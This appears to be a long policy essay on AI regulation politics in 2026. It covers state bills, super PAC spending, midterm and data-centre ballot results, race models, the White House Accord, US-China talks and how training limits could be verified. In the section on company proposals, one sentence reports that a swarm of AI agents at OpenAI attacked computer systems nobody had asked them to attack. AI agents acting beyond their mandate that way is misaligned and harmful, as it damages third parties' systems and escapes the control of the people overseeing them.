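Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Support has risen from 60% in December 2025 to 66%, while 12% want less regulation, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but the non-partisan AP-NORC Center found similar views. In its poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

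But few voters choose AI when they have to pick a single issue. Only 3% told NBC News in October that AI data centres were the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

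NBC's exit poll seems to contradict this. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in the poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Most of the difference probably comes from the question. Someone who cares most about prices, then health care, then AI is counted if a pollster asks about major factors, but not if the pollster asks for the top issue. Reason also points out that many people expect data centres to raise electricity bills, so some of those who named the cost of living may have had AI partly in mind.

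CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a new data centre in their area, but most of those opponents still voted for Republican candidates. Politicians have less reason to act on such a low-priority opinion, because it rarely makes anyone lose an election.

### A veto and two weaker laws

California nearly enacted a strong AI law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the final bill passed both houses in August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out the largest models, ignored how people would use them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

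This looks like a case of an organised majority losing to one person with a veto. California's legislature could have overridden Newsom with a two-thirds vote, but it had not overridden any governor in more than forty years. It is harder to show that the companies' wealth explains the veto. Newsom's objection had some merit, since a small model can also be dangerous, and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning some changes, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

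Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
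| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Companies must be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | No |

Ozone protection and the nuclear test ban moved forward once the parties able to block them could accept the remedy. The same seems to have happened with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure can help outsiders spot dangers earlier and legislators write better laws later. But neither law lets officials stop a company from training or releasing a model they think could cause a catastrophe.

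### Who gets to make the rules?

The industry has put much of its effort into preemption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state laws. It argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to The Next Web (2026). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

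That was a bad defeat for a wealthy industry. The obstacles to passing a law in Congress worked against the companies this time, because they needed a new law. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing one.

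A strict federal law could protect people in states that have no AI rules, and the harm from an AI disaster would not be confined to California. But Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so preempting state laws without replacing them would leave less regulation than there is now.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, the people who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard is difficult to apply to a new technology, because officials may not be able to prove that a disaster is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said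 was imprecise and promised to rewrite. Neither the draft nor the voluntary commitments that several companies signed at the White House in September are law.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act of 2024, which applies in all 27 member countries. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applicants or runs medical devices. Those duties were mostly due in August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product.

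The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. These apps have identifiable victims and few respectable defenders, whereas the high-risk rules would have cost thousands of ordinary businesses money. The EU can evidently still act quickly against a harmful use of AI when hardly anyone influential loses by it. The delay to the high-risk rules is weaker evidence about how the EU handles catastrophic risk, because separate rules cover the most powerful models.

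### AI money on both sides

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were among the other biggest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million.

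A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit connected with it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network. Anthropic said its gift could not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). But a gift for public education can free up other donors' money for campaigns, so that condition may matter less than it seems.

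Both networks accept some regulation, such as rules to protect children. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, describes their differences as subtler than being for or against regulation. They disagree most clearly about state regulation. Anthropic said that the group it was funding opposed freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU (2026).

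Gage also describes two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which wanted to make AI money a political liability. Their supporters include AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

A few wealthy people and companies are paying for much of the campaign on both sides of these elections, so the contest is not simply between the industry and the public. Anthropic is a large stakeholder in Olson's sense, and part of what it pays for could benefit people who contribute nothing. It may also hope for rules that suit it better than they suit its rivals. The funders on both sides could stop paying whenever they like.

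### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for this money range from about $50 million to more than $500 million. Part of the reason, according to White in *Tech Influence Watch*, is that donations, super PAC funds and election spending are the same money at three stages. Adding them together would count many dollars more than once. Some totals also include cryptocurrency companies, which spent much more than AI companies. Four of the figures below come from White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026).

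| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $526.6 million | Political donations by crypto and AI companies and people connected with them | White |
| About $500 million | Political donations by companies in all industries | Public Citizen |
| $250 million | Spending on federal races by crypto and AI super PACs | White |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies and their leaders to the industry's political groups | Campaign Legal Center |
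| $79 million | Spending on federal races by AI super PACs | White |
| $72.3 million | The same, from a tracker run by the publication Transformer | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Spending in primaries by Leading the Future and Public First | Sledge |

The best estimate is that AI super PACs spent $70–80 million on candidates. The two estimates probably differ because the trackers include different groups.

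Transformer's tracker attributes $27.9 million of its $72.3 million in candidate spending to the industry side and $44.4 million to groups that want tighter rules. Those groups therefore spent about 60% more on candidates than the industry side, which is not what most people would expect from Olson's theory. But these figures leave out lobbying and general advertising about AI, and Leading the Future, which is on the industry side, had raised far more than that side spent on candidates.

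### The race that Alex Bores lost

The biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the combined amount slightly lower, at $21.3 million. On either count, the two networks spent over 40% of their total primary spending on this one race.

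Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped to defeat its best-known opponent, but the seat still went to a candidate who wanted AI safety rules. Public First could claim that as a partial success, although it had spent nearly twice as much as its rival and its candidate had lost.

The researcher Molly White told NPR in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and suggested that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other politicians. A legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could attract $8 million in hostile advertising. Election results can't be used to count the bills that go unwritten for that reason.

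The campaigns showed little sign of such fear, though. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported after the June primaries that candidates who favoured AI safety rules had not been silenced. Instead, the industry's super PACs became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races in the general election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

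### The results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

Its other money went mostly to safe seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (2026) shows how this can inflate a success rate. The crypto network Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

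Some of the most striking figures on the election are also weak evidence about AI. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, and that the PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But about $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

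The larger difficulty is that Democrats did well almost everywhere, flipping more than 40 House seats. These are the notable results that Gage lists for each network, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost; Ricketts won |

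Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks supported opposite sides, the industry's candidate won, and he was the Democrat. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California, but he too ran in a good year for Democrats.

The same problem affects the record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. All 11 of their targets lost, but that count includes Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice, and nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of faster AI development. We can't interpret that figure without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.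 If 80% of all House Republicans did, we would expect 12 of any 15 losers to have such a record by chance.

By contrast, Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who advertised about data centres did worse than those who didn't. That could be because the issue sways few voters, because Republicans had also turned against data centres, or because candidates ran the ads in districts that were already hard to win.

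So the elections show that AI money could not reliably win competitive races against a strong national swing, but not that it was useless. A donation to a safe incumbent can buy access without changing any votes, and the industry might have done better in a year that favoured Republicans.

### Forty votes against data centres

The clearest result came from local ballots, where voters could decide about data centres without also choosing a party. The side opposing development won on 40 of the 41 measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

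More than half of the measures were in Ohio, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Several of these measures won over 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Places that vote on data centres are probably not typical, because somebody there was worried enough to put the question on the ballot. Still, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told Newsweek that Republican and Democratic areas voted in much the same way.

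Few of the arguments were about losing control of AI. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) also mentions local control, and Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) mentions pollution. The theory of exposure predicts this, because people can see and hear a data centre and read their electricity bills, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe isn't tied to a particular place. The neighbours of a building site are also a small group, so they can organise more easily.

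Some of the anger was about AI more broadly. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not mad about one specific thing. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether the centres would be used to spy on them. Some of the opposition might therefore remain even if a government lowered electricity bills.

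Local bans do little by themselves to reduce catastrophic risk. A company that cannot build in one Ohio town can try the next one. A slower race to build more powerful AI is a public good, so a town that turns down a data centre gives up tax revenue for a benefit it shares with the whole world. The vote was winnable because the town's voters were protecting their own water and power, but this motive gives them no particular reason to care where the company goes next.

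State governments could have more effect. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data centre construction, and Gina Hinojosa won in Texas after demanding an immediate one. If enough states agreed, AI companies would at least face higher costs and delays in expanding their computing power, though they could still build abroad.

### Will the new Congress pass a law?

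The new Congress meets in January 2027. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer expects it to pass a law on frontier models within months and thinks Trump might even sign it, according to Newton's *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026). Without the president's signature, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses.

Newton is less confident because of what happened with social media. From 2018, Congress spent about four years holding angry hearings, and one subcommittee wrote a 450-page report. The only law that resulted was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced, and the United States still has no comprehensive privacy law. Newton partly blames disagreement over what "safe" social media would be. Some people wanted less harassment, others wanted more privacy or fewer notifications, and each goal needed a different law.

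The coalition against AI has the same weakness, because it includes people who worry about jobs, children, electricity prices and human extinction. In Hendrix's *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (2026), the policy researcher Brian Chen points out that politicians of every kind can now offer some measure on AI and say they are standing up to big tech. A member of Congress could vote to protect households from higher electricity bills, tell voters the problem is dealt with, and do nothing about frontier models.

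Social media offers one hopeful lesson. Congress failed to act, but juries and state attorneys general did, and the states won a settlement from Meta worth roughly $17 billion, along with time limits for teenagers. Courts are much less useful against a catastrophe because they mostly deal with harm that has already happened. Persily thinks existing liability law could handle some of the damage AI does but would be inadequate for an existential risk.

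### Changing the rules on political money

The Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter campaign finance laws, argues that big donors drown out the public and tend to get the policies they pay for. The November results are some evidence against the second part of this claim, at least in elections. The Center has a stronger case on influence between elections. AI companies were among the donors that gave millions of dollars to Trump's inauguration, and his administration later took their side on state laws. Trump may have agreed with them anyway, so this does not prove that the donations affected his policy.

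The Center proposes three reforms:

1. Stronger disclosure rules, so that voters can find out who is paying for a campaign.
2. Stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs must be independent of candidates and parties.
3. An end to the legal framework, which the Supreme Court established in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), that allows unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires.

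Congress could do most of the first two by ordinary law. The third would require either a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. That is very unlikely to happen before companies build much more powerful AI.

The case for disclosure is the strongest, because it imposes little burden and applies equally to both sides. Public First's non-profit does not publish a list of its donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them. A spending limit is harder to judge, because such rules did not explain the differences between countries in Persson and Sundell's study, and in 2026 a limit would have reduced the money available to candidates who wanted stricter AI rules by more than it reduced the industry's money.

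## Can rival AI companies and governments restrain themselves together?

Even a strict American law on frontier AI would not bind developers in China, so slowing the race would require rival companies and governments to restrain themselves together.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled competition between developers as a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some ceiling, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

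A team gets 1 point if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. Its score when a rival succeeds depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. An enmity of 0 means a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and an enmity of 1 means it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it already had a half chance of winning, and the risk of disaster if it wins is now 0.01 higher, so it loses 0.005. The team gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety of 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%.

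With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it worries less about the risks it would run if it won. The teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. In general, safety in this version equals the ceiling divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas give these chances of disaster. The first two columns use an enmity of 1 and a ceiling of 1:

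| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, half the enmity | Two teams, twice the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

A higher ceiling on capability makes the race safer because skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and the ceiling is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

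Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is known, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety of 0.6, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader. This is an argument for letting a careful developer stay well ahead, provided that someone can tell which developer is careful.

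The percentages aren't reliable forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or the ceiling. An enmity of 1 seems too high if a disaster means human extinction, because few people would consider a rival's success equally bad. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of which can penalize carelessness.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues later modelled a race over many rounds, in which developers copy whatever strategy is doing well. If the race can be won soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation can help. In a longer race, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules could do harm. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race can help to start one.

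### What the companies have proposed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study, but he now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

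His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second may require government help, because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

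*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Four to six such waits would add up to about a year. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

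David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks had already opposed much AI regulation. CGTN (2026) quotes an earlier post in which he called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

There is some reason to suspect that the plan serves the companies' own interests. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Audits also take up a larger share of a small newcomer's budget than of a large company's, so support from rival chief executives does not show that the plan is disinterested. On the other hand, limiting how fast the strongest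 models advance would hold back whichever company was ahead. A company can also profit from a rule that protects everyone, as DuPont did from limits on CFCs. It is more useful to ask whether outsiders could detect and stop dangerous training than whether the companies' motives are pure.

### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also promised protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, and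 that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee safety.

Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* that none of this is legally binding. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These promises are about how carefully the companies work rather than how fast.

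Under the Accord, the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor has access to everything it needs and whether the company changes its plans when the auditor finds a problem.

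A signer deciding whether to break its promises weighs the gain against the chance of getting caught and the resulting loss. Suppose cheating is worth $10 billion to a company and outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering it. The company has a financial reason to keep its promise only if getting caught would cost it more than $40 billion. If embedded evaluators raise the chance of discovery to 80%, that threshold falls to $12.5 billion.

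The Accord carries no fines, so for now any penalty for breaking it has to come from lost customers, angry employees or the government's displeasure. Employees may matter most, because they know what is happening and many have already signed a letter asking for restraint. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, which could add a government penalty.

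Amodei also relies on a gentler mechanism, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could well spread practices that are cheap compared with the value of a good engineer, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up several months' lead. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, but that getting ahead also speeds up the whole field.

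### Do a few giants find it easier to agree?

Olson's reasoning implies that six companies should find it easier to agree than sixty. The race model also gives a reason to prefer fewer competitors, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, although that would concentrate power further.

The six signers of the Accord do not include Chinese developers. If the signers slow down and an outsider does not, the signers' lead shrinks, and in the race model a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. A small group can also agree on weak rules as easily as strong ones. Concentration makes a deal among the leading American companies more likely, but it does little to bring in outside developers, who could undo the deal.

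### Declarations without the main rivals

Governments could fill the gap in the companies' agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

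Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

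The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But neither the UN framework nor the Compact exists yet, and a text that has to satisfy more governments is likely to contain more qualifiers such as "where appropriate".

### Washington and Beijing start talking

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have made some progress. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

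In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

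Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

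Bessent afterwards described a more specific agreement, though not a very precise one. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later only that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

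The warning channel is useful even between governments that don't trust each other, because both would lose if one mistook an accident for an attack. But it does nothing to slow the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. In the race model, a longer American lead gives American developers more room to be careful, but the restrictions may also increase enmity, which makes both sides less careful. The model can't show which effect is larger.

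### Will a binding agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued before the autumn's meetings that a lasting system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse for governments than coordination.

Rivalry is the first obstacle to international limits on AI. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so Chatham House sees no incentive for it to accept such limits. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training methods or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smaller countries depend on the two leaders for technology and would rather secure access to it than demand strict rules.

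International institutions are too weak to break this deadlock. The UN usually can't overrule its members, and because it works by consensus, the least willing government can weaken an agreement. Chatham House adds that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard for them to agree on how large a risk is or whether someone has broken a rule.

Public agencies also have far less money than the companies. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, which is less than the companies would spend in a day at that rate. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. These figures overstate the agencies' disadvantage a little, since inspecting a data centre costs much less than building one.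 The lack of staff and access is probably more serious, because regulators mostly have to rely on what developers choose to report or let them test.

The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI and have agreed on a warning channel, although Chatham House thought that competition had brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office, but in June 2026 he issued an order on frontier AI that even a leading Democratic senator welcomed, according to O'Brien (2026). The Accord followed in September. These steps came after some alarming incidents, but without a catastrophe.

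The argument about American incentives was also too simple, because the United States does have something to gain from a deal with China. An agreement might limit Chinese companies, which American law can't do, and Bessent himself complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks.

But Chatham House's main prediction was about durable and enforceable cooperation, and it has held up so far. The Accord is voluntary, the Paris Call sets no common limits, and Trump and Xi have not defined their guardrails. Governments showed in the autumn that they will talk and make promises before a crisis, but none has yet accepted a limit that another government could check.

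### What would inspectors have to find out?

Auditors have to check different things for different promises. To verify a company's safety tests, they need to know that the company tested the same model it is using and didn't leave out bad results. A limit on using AI to build AI is harder to check, because the work happens inside the company and may not lead to a product for months. Evaluators would have to see how much of the research the model was doing, which is one reason Amodei wants them to have the same access as employees.

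To check compliance with a treaty that limits large training runs, inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and what they are computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run each one came from. The detailed checks would run on computers that both sides trusted, so the developer would not have to hand over its model. If this worked, it would answer much of China's objection.

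If a secret training run uses 1% of a country's chips, inspectors who check just 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the run is using. But they can sample only the chips they know about. To find a hidden data centre, they would need sales records from chip makers, satellite images, information about electricity use and perhaps an employee willing to talk. They would also need to inspect often, because a yearly inspection may find a three-month run too late. And as developers learn to train strong models with fewer chips, a limit on chips that once covered every dangerous run will start to miss some.

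The military pledge may be the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for a human's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Few armed forces would let a rival inspect that software.

Inspections could even make a race worse if they revealed exactly how capable a rival is, because in the race model a leader that discovers its lead is small cuts its precautions. But a government has more reason to keep its promises if it knows its rival is doing the same, so inspectors should report whether each side is within the agreed limits and as little as possible about how good its models are. That might also make inspections easier to accept for a government that fears looking weak, as Khrushchev's did during the talks on a nuclear test ban.

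## Would an AI disaster or near miss bring action in time?

Many people who want binding limits on AI expect governments to accept them only after something goes badly wrong. They hope for a warning shot, an event that harms or alarms people but falls short of catastrophe and leaves time to deal with the larger danger. However, an event shocking enough to make governments act might well kill people.

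People sometimes act before a disaster. Americans gave up CFC sprays before anyone had found a hole in the ozone layer. But a disaster isn't always enough to prompt action. More than 31,000 Londoners died of cholera before Parliament approved the money for new sewers.

### When a disaster changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto a government's agenda. Under Thomas Birkland's later, stricter definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which will change the agenda.

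Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. One oil spill is a clear example of a disaster that led to action. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues recount in *During Disaster* (2021). Anyone could see the oil on the beaches, nobody doubted which ship it came from, and Congress already had remedies to debate.

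School shootings are just as visible but don't often change American policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that campaigners on such divisive subjects flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem and its solution. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland similarly found that organised groups often try to widen an issue after an event, or to contain it. A disaster therefore seems most likely to change policy when the harm is visible, an organised group has a remedy ready, and most people agree on the cause.

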